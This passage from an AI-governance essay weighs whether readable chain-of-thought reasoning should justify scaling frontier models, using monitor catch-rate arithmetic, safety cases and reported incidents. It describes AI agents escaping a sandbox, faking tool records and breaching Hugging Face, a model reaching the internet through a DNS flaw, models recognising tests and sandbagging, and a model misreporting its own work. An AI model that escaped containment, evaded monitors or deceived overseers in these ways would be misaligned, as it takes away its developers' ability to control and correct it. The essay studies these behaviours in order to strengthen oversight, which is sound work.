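Redwood's proposal doesn't specify a depth or score at which a company must stop. The policy document could still be the basis for a combined rule, under which a company using a suspicious architecture would bear the burden of proof and have to meet a standard of evidence it had published in advance. This would partly address the worry about fights after training, because the company could no longer choose the standard after seeing the results.

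The long reply to Hubinger similarly suggests that companies could commit to publishing monitorability results without having to reach a passing score. They would then have less reason to game the tests, and could include methods that are too unreliable to decide whether a model goes ahead. For example, one team could train a hidden flaw into a model and another could try to find it. The drawback is that a company could publish an alarming result and carry on.

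Some reporting already exists beyond the companies' own system cards. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The report covers evaluations and safety measures, includes reports from external evaluators, and must contain five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. TNW points out that only inputs and outputs remain when reasoning no longer appears as text, so the samples could show outsiders what a latent-reasoning model did but not how it got there. The deadline also comes well after an architecture rule would apply, and after the internal use that concerns Hubinger.

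The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommends parts of both rules but not a halt to scaling. It recommends that developers publish standard monitorability evaluations and use the scores when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. For example, a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but much harder to read. The brief favors architectures that need written reasoning, but only until interpretability offers similar insight. It doesn't recommend making the chains of thought themselves public, because public attention would give companies a reason to clean them up.

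The preferences about architecture and about training chains of thought to look nice apply only "all else equal", and the brief adds that other considerations may override its recommendations. All else is rarely equal when a company chooses an architecture, and the company could cite the training compute that looping saves as a reason to set the preference aside. The proposed evaluations would measure the clarity and coherence of the reasoning as well as its faithfulness. A developer could improve the first two by training the text to look nice, which the brief advises against.

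Pachocki wants companies' voluntary commitments to become mandatory safety bars for continued development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Someone would still have to decide what to measure for these bars.

### Four invented models

Suppose an architecture rule prohibits models with an NLS depth above 34,000, and an outcome rule requires a monitor to catch at least 95% of elicited sabotage attempts. A developer that adopted both rules would still go ahead with the model that recognises the tests and the one that openly helps build weapons.

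| Invented model | Architecture rule | Outcome rule | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in hidden states for 1,000 steps. With good interpretability tools, the monitor catches 97% of attempts. | Stops it before training | Allows it | The architecture rule may block a safe model. The outcome rule may allow a model whose other dangerous behaviour the tools can't detect. |
| Ordinary transformer. Graders penalised every mention of misconduct in its reasoning, and the monitor catches 70% of attempts. | Allows it | Stops it after training | The architecture rule misses the concealment. The outcome rule detects it only after the developer has paid for the model. |
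| Ordinary transformer with a long no-text horizon. It recognises the tests and gets caught on purpose in 98% of attempts, but the monitor would catch only 60% of real ones. | Allows it | Allows it | Both rules allow a model that can evade its monitor. |
| Ordinary transformer that writes down everything it does. The monitor catches 99% of attempts, but the model helps users build weapons when they ask. | Allows it | Allows it | Both rules allow a dangerous model, because it hides nothing. |

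## Legibility as permission to scale or as one required condition

A modest argument for treating readable reasoning as permission to scale is that, while models reason in text, developers can find and correct what goes wrong, and stopping would do more harm than good. This argument doesn't require claiming that readable reasoning makes a model safe. Much of the argument is right, and any alternative should keep those parts.

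### The case for permission

Some failures appear only when people use a capable model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using a model trained for long-running tasks, it failed in ways that existing tests had missed, and its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to behave better over long tasks, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI would not have learned about these failures if it had halted before building the model, and would probably have found them harder to understand if the model had reasoned in hidden states.

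Halting also has drawbacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that merely meeting stricter security standards caused OpenAI significant costs and delays in its frontier research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because AI could advance medicine and reduce poverty. His company would lose money in a pause, but others share some of his worry. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that even a slower pace would do more good than harm, since governments might regulate badly. If slowing down becomes necessary, they would have companies move resources from the riskiest research into safety work and into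 spreading the benefits of existing AI, which would have much smaller drawbacks than a complete halt.

Permission to scale based on legibility could also discourage latent designs. Obsolete, a publication otherwise scathing about the industry's voluntary commitments, observes that companies had largely avoided tempting but dangerous training techniques until the reports about Astra. They were held back by a taboo, without any penalty. A written rule would add a commercial reason. If latent reasoning saved a company 10% of its training compute, the saving would not be worth losing the right to build its next model.

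The deterrent still works when legibility is only one of several required conditions, because a company that gives up readable reasoning still loses its permission to scale. It weakens only if the company expects to fail another condition anyway, since it then has nothing to lose by adopting a latent design. That is a reason to set conditions that a careful developer can meet. Developers can also study legible models as well under several conditions as under one. The only reason to prefer fewer conditions is the drawbacks of a halt, since each extra condition is another possible reason to stop.

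### Reasoning that nobody read in time

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tests the claim that developers can catch misbehaviour in readable models. OpenAI was measuring how well an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. According to its technical report, it ran them in a sandbox and disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could really do. Before the attack, agents had used Artifactory, an internal software service, to communicate with one another in May, and in early July they had compromised it and caused an outage.

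The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* gives a timeline based largely on Reuters reporting. The agents first tried to escape as early as 9 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI employees found clues in internal logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, at least a week after the first signs.

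The readable reasoning was valuable to the outside investigators afterwards, but its role in identifying the agents is less clear. Galetti (2026) writes in an opinion column, *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, that inspection of the chains of thought forced OpenAI to admit responsibility, but cites no source. The Decoder's account mentions only the logs.

The same records did not stop the attack. The models ran on a separate system that OpenAI didn't monitor by default. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger thezvi argued that the model was not working hard to cover its tracks and that OpenAI "just didn't look". The first claim is too generous, because agents faked tool records. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and notes that similar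 behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The case for permission depends on developers learning from failures before those failures do serious harm. Here OpenAI learned after its models had broken into another company, and the damage was limited partly by luck.

OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, according to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Under the procedure that Help Net Security describes, staff should pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Staff following that procedure would have stopped the agents about an hour after the escape, more than 29 hours before the breach.

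The replay is good evidence that the records contained enough to catch these agents in time. It is weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI expanded the system after the attack, when it already knew what the agents had done. The replay also doesn't show how much the readable text contributed, because the system's first layer looks for patterns in the model's internal activity, and later layers examine its tool use as well as its reasoning.

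A real case from September is more convincing. A model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, and reached the live internet. The monitoring system worked, flagging this within 15 minutes, but containment had already failed by then. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it was raised. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of the order.

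Monitoring models this closely takes money and staff. Help Net Security reports that the system adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it monitors (the compute used to run models rather than train them). A rule based only on whether a model reasons in text would not distinguish July's unmonitored evaluation from the same evaluation with monitors running.

### What a clean record is worth

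Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming. She runs a monitor over its reasoning and the monitor finds nothing. How far her estimate should fall depends on how often the monitor catches schemers and how often it wrongly flags honest models.

Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest models, and 100 out of every 1,000 models like this one scheme. The monitor then clears 855 of the 900 honest models. If it catches 80% of the schemers, it also clears the other 20, so about 2.3% of the 875 cleared models are schemers. If it catches only 20% of the schemers, it clears 80 of them, and they make up about 8.6% of the 935 cleared models.

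Bayes' rule gives the same result for any numbers. With p for the starting probability of scheming, c for the share of schemers the monitor catches and f for the share of honest models it wrongly flags:

P(scheming, given a clean record) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Share of schemers the monitor catches | Chance of scheming after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 2.3% |
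| 50% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 8.6% |

The monitor would have to catch about 91% of schemers to bring the estimate down to 1%. Even 1% may be too high, depending on what the model could do and what the developer plans to build with it.

The catch rate depends on training as well as architecture. Xiong and colleagues made one design much harder to monitor just by training it on harder problems. The rate also depends on the monitor and on whether anyone runs it. A monitor that nobody runs catches no schemers and flags no honest models, so a clean record leaves the estimate at 10%. Anyone who concludes that scheming would have been seen because the model thinks in text is assuming a catch rate near the top of the table without having measured it.

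A defender of permission could answer that developers have thousands of records for each model, so even a poor monitor gets many chances. But clean records after the first add very little if the model leaves its scheming out of all of them for the same reason. If the records were independent, ten clean ones at a 20% catch rate would lower the estimate from 10% to about 2%. However, a model that leaves its scheming out of one transcript probably does so for a reason that applies to the others. It may be able to scheme without writing, or its training may have taught it to keep scheming out of the text.

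Developers can estimate the catch rate by testing the monitor on known misbehaviour. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI described such tests in October 2026. The tests used recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors. Recorded incidents are a biased sample because somebody had to notice them first. If ten incidents occurred and people noticed six, a monitor that catches all six scores 100%, though it might have missed the other four. Simulated incidents avoid this bias but depend on the developer's guesses about how a model would misbehave.

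### A permission that scaling uses up

Permission to scale lets a developer build a new model, and the catch rate measured on the old one may not apply to it. Suppose the developer relies on the 2.3% chance of scheming and builds a successor that is twice as likely to scheme, and the monitor catches only 40% of such schemers instead of 80%. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would scheme, and the monitor would clear 120 of them along with 760 honest models. A clean record would then leave a 13.6% chance that the model is scheming.

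Recent models have become harder to monitor, and the trend continued after GPT-6 Astra's release. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi discusses in detail in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the new model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Monitors that see both its reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. If this pattern holds, scaling will remove the legibility that justified it. Yet a permission to scale based on architecture would never lapse, because the model would still be writing English.

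A developer could sensibly scale in small steps and measure again after each one, but then it would be the new measurement that justified the next step. Readable text would matter because it makes part of that measurement possible. The developer would also get each result only after at least some of the training, which carries its own risks, as when the model got past the network restrictions in September. OpenAI relies less on reading the model's reasoning than it would if it treated legibility as permission to scale. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

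Some critics think no conditions would justify continued scaling. Obsolete argues that nobody can be trusted to build AI designed to replace people, and that companies shouldn't be allowed to try. On this view, it makes no difference whether a model reasons in text or how well developers can monitor it, because a perfectly readable, perfectly obedient model could still replace people.

Amodei disagrees fundamentally because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether companies will do both. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the allegation is true, it is strong evidence against letting companies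 judge whether they have met their own conditions, but it would not show that conditions fail when somebody else enforces them. The objection that people should not build such systems at all would remain, regardless of the evidence about monitors.

### Building a case from several conditions

Safety-critical industries use safety cases for decisions of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to make the argument, and the case fails if an essential part is missing. Under a simple permission, by contrast, the developer may go ahead unless one specified thing has gone wrong.

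Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, sets out how reading a model's reasoning could fit into such an argument. The easiest safety case for a developer to make is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. Once models are too capable for that, the developer can argue that supervision would stop the model, or that the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably wouldn't choose to. (A developer could also rely on the judgement of another AI system, but would then have to show that this system is competent and trustworthy.) Chain-of-thought monitoring can support an argument from supervision if two claims hold:

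- The model can't carry out the dangerous task without writing out its reasoning.
- If it does write out the reasoning it needs, the monitor will detect it.

Schulz's example is a model copying itself out of the company's computers. The developer first tests this ability while preventing the model from writing any reasoning. If the model fails, it would presumably need written reasoning to succeed, so the developer has to show that a monitor would catch that reasoning, even when the model has instructions for evading the monitor. If the model passes, reading its reasoning is no protection against this route, and the developer needs a separate argument that doesn't depend on reading. Even a successful argument covers only self-copying, and the full case has to cover every other route to catastrophe.

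The test without reasoning can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do silently. An overestimate, which is an error on the safe side, might occur if the model uses its answer as a scratchpad. The more dangerous error is an underestimate, which might occur because the model had no filler text or underperformed on purpose.

Schulz doesn't require complete faithfulness. A model can include irrelevant remarks in its reasoning as long as it can't work out anything dangerous unnoticed. His argument also doesn't strictly require reasoning in text, so a model like Coconut could qualify if someone found a reliable way to translate its hidden states into something a monitor can read. The legibility condition should therefore concern what overseers can read. For now this makes little practical difference, because nobody has a translator reliable enough to replace text.

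A rule for scaling with this structure would need at least these conditions:

- **Legibility in use:** Monitors read the reasoning while the model works, and the developer has measured how much they catch.
- **Limited ability without text:** What the model can do silently stays well below what a dangerous plan would require.
- **No training pressure on the reasoning:** Graders don't see the chain of thought, and the developer checks its records to confirm this.
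- **Independent evidence:** Tests of behaviour, measurements of internal activity and containment each support the case without relying on what the model wrote.

The limit on silent ability supports Schulz's claim about what the model can't do without writing. The ban on training pressure helps keep the text informative, so an earlier measurement of the monitor is less likely to go out of date. Independent evidence covers misconduct that requires no reasoning, as well as models that do harm openly because a user asked them to.

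Unlike a decision about release, a decision to scale concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so the developer can't run any of these tests on it in advance. The developer can partly solve this by making the case in stages, testing the current model before training starts, then testing saved versions of the new one during training and continuing only if each version passes. The case for starting would have to rest mainly on containment, since that is the only part that doesn't require knowing what the new model will be like. Even so, containment has to be strong enough for the most capable model the run might plausibly produce.

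### Checks that fail together

Several conditions are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer has two checks, and each misses 20% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, only 4% of dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If the same trait lets a model evade both checks, as many as 20% can get past both, in which case the second check adds nothing.

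For the overseer whose estimate fell from 10% to 2.3% after one clean record, a second independent check with the same error rates would lower it to about 0.5%. If both checks missed the same models, her estimate would barely move. Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose 10% of dangerous models have a trait that defeats both checks, and each check independently misses one in nine of the others. Each check alone then misses 20% of dangerous models (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9), and both together miss about 11% (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)²).

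The ability to recognise tests is an obvious trait of this kind. A model that knows it is being tested can behave well and also write innocent reasoning, so behavioural tests and chain-of-thought monitoring fail together. Measurements of internal activity may still catch this model, but if the developer trained them on examples that people labelled by reading the text, they are less independent than they look because they may miss what those readers missed.

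The Hugging Face incident shows that a human assumption can have the same effect. The Decoder reports that the models ran without the usual guardrails because OpenAI expected them to stay inside the sandbox. When containment failed, little other protection was in place. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that security controls must be robust and independent of one another. It also states that the system-level guardrails in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe, so the company already had a second check and hadn't applied it.

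The benefit of a second check also depends on how a developer connects it to the first. In the system that Help Net Security describes, classifiers of the model's internal activity pass possible concerns to automated investigators. If the investigators see only what the classifiers pass on, both have to work. If each independently catches 80% of cases, the system would catch 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and miss 36%, while either check alone would miss 20%. If either check could raise an alarm on its own, the system would miss 4%. Some of OpenAI's monitoring may run side by side like this, since OpenAI has said that monitors evaluate the chain of thought across all of Astra's work as an agent.

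Greater capability can weaken every check at once. A more capable model may do more of its reasoning without writing it out, recognise more tests and find more ways out of a sandbox. If scaling doubles the miss rate of each of two checks from 20% to 40%, the share of attempts that both miss rises from 4% to 16%, even if the misses are independent. Developers can look for shared weaknesses by running all their checks on the same planted misbehaviour and counting the attempts that get past every one. If two checks each miss 20 out of 100 attempts and 18 of those are the same attempts, the second check catches only two of the 20 that the first one misses.

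### What developers require now

In the largest developers' published conditions, readable reasoning is at most one item among several. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework works mainly through alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company draws up a response plan, which governance bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve. According to Business Standard, the company also combines automated assessments with specialists who try to break its safeguards, and reports separately on advanced capabilities. These thresholds can require action whatever form a model's reasoning takes, but how strict the approval process is depends on the reviewers.

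Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company), speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He writes that Anthropic has begun to follow these principles voluntarily. The proposal is broader than a rule about legibility, because its speed limits would apply whether or not a model's reasoning is readable.

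Anthropic's existing policy is looser than that language might suggest. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by thezvi, describes risk reports every three to six months, a roadmap for safety work, and points at which senior executives, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a major advance in capability. The post calls this "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. A condition that a developer can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient is weaker than a required condition, even if the developer intends to keep it.

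OpenAI has come closest to describing a safety case for scaling. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse rigorously than aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines built on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, automated graders shouldn't see the model's reasoning, and developers should track how often models recognise tests and set levels of recognition that block progress. Developers should also store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and have a system that can pause a run automatically.

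These guidelines cover several of the conditions above, including the ban on training pressure, which an architecture trigger leaves out. Their main limit is that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. OpenAI's account from November fills part of that gap. According to the account, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and it keeps frontier training off the live internet. Teams of its strongest models also repeatedly try to break out of the research systems, which tests containment against attackers of roughly the right ability.

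OpenAI has applied conditions of this kind at least twice. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August and, according to OpenAI, restarted it on 28 August after raising the safety and security requirements for the training environment. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, cites an interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes with outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI therefore stopped the release because of the model's behaviour, which neither an architecture trigger nor a permission for text reasoning would have taken into account. OpenAI still hopes to use the same base model for further training, so the cancellation doesn't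 prevent further scaling.

OpenAI judges its own evidence in all these cases, though outsiders have begun to check some of it. In November it signed agreements with four organisations. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims that Apollo will test:

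- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion don't produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Legibility matters most to the last of these claims, and the other three can fail while it holds. But the claims are not fully separate, because if Apollo can't trust the reasoning, it will also have more trouble establishing that no model attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI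 declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.
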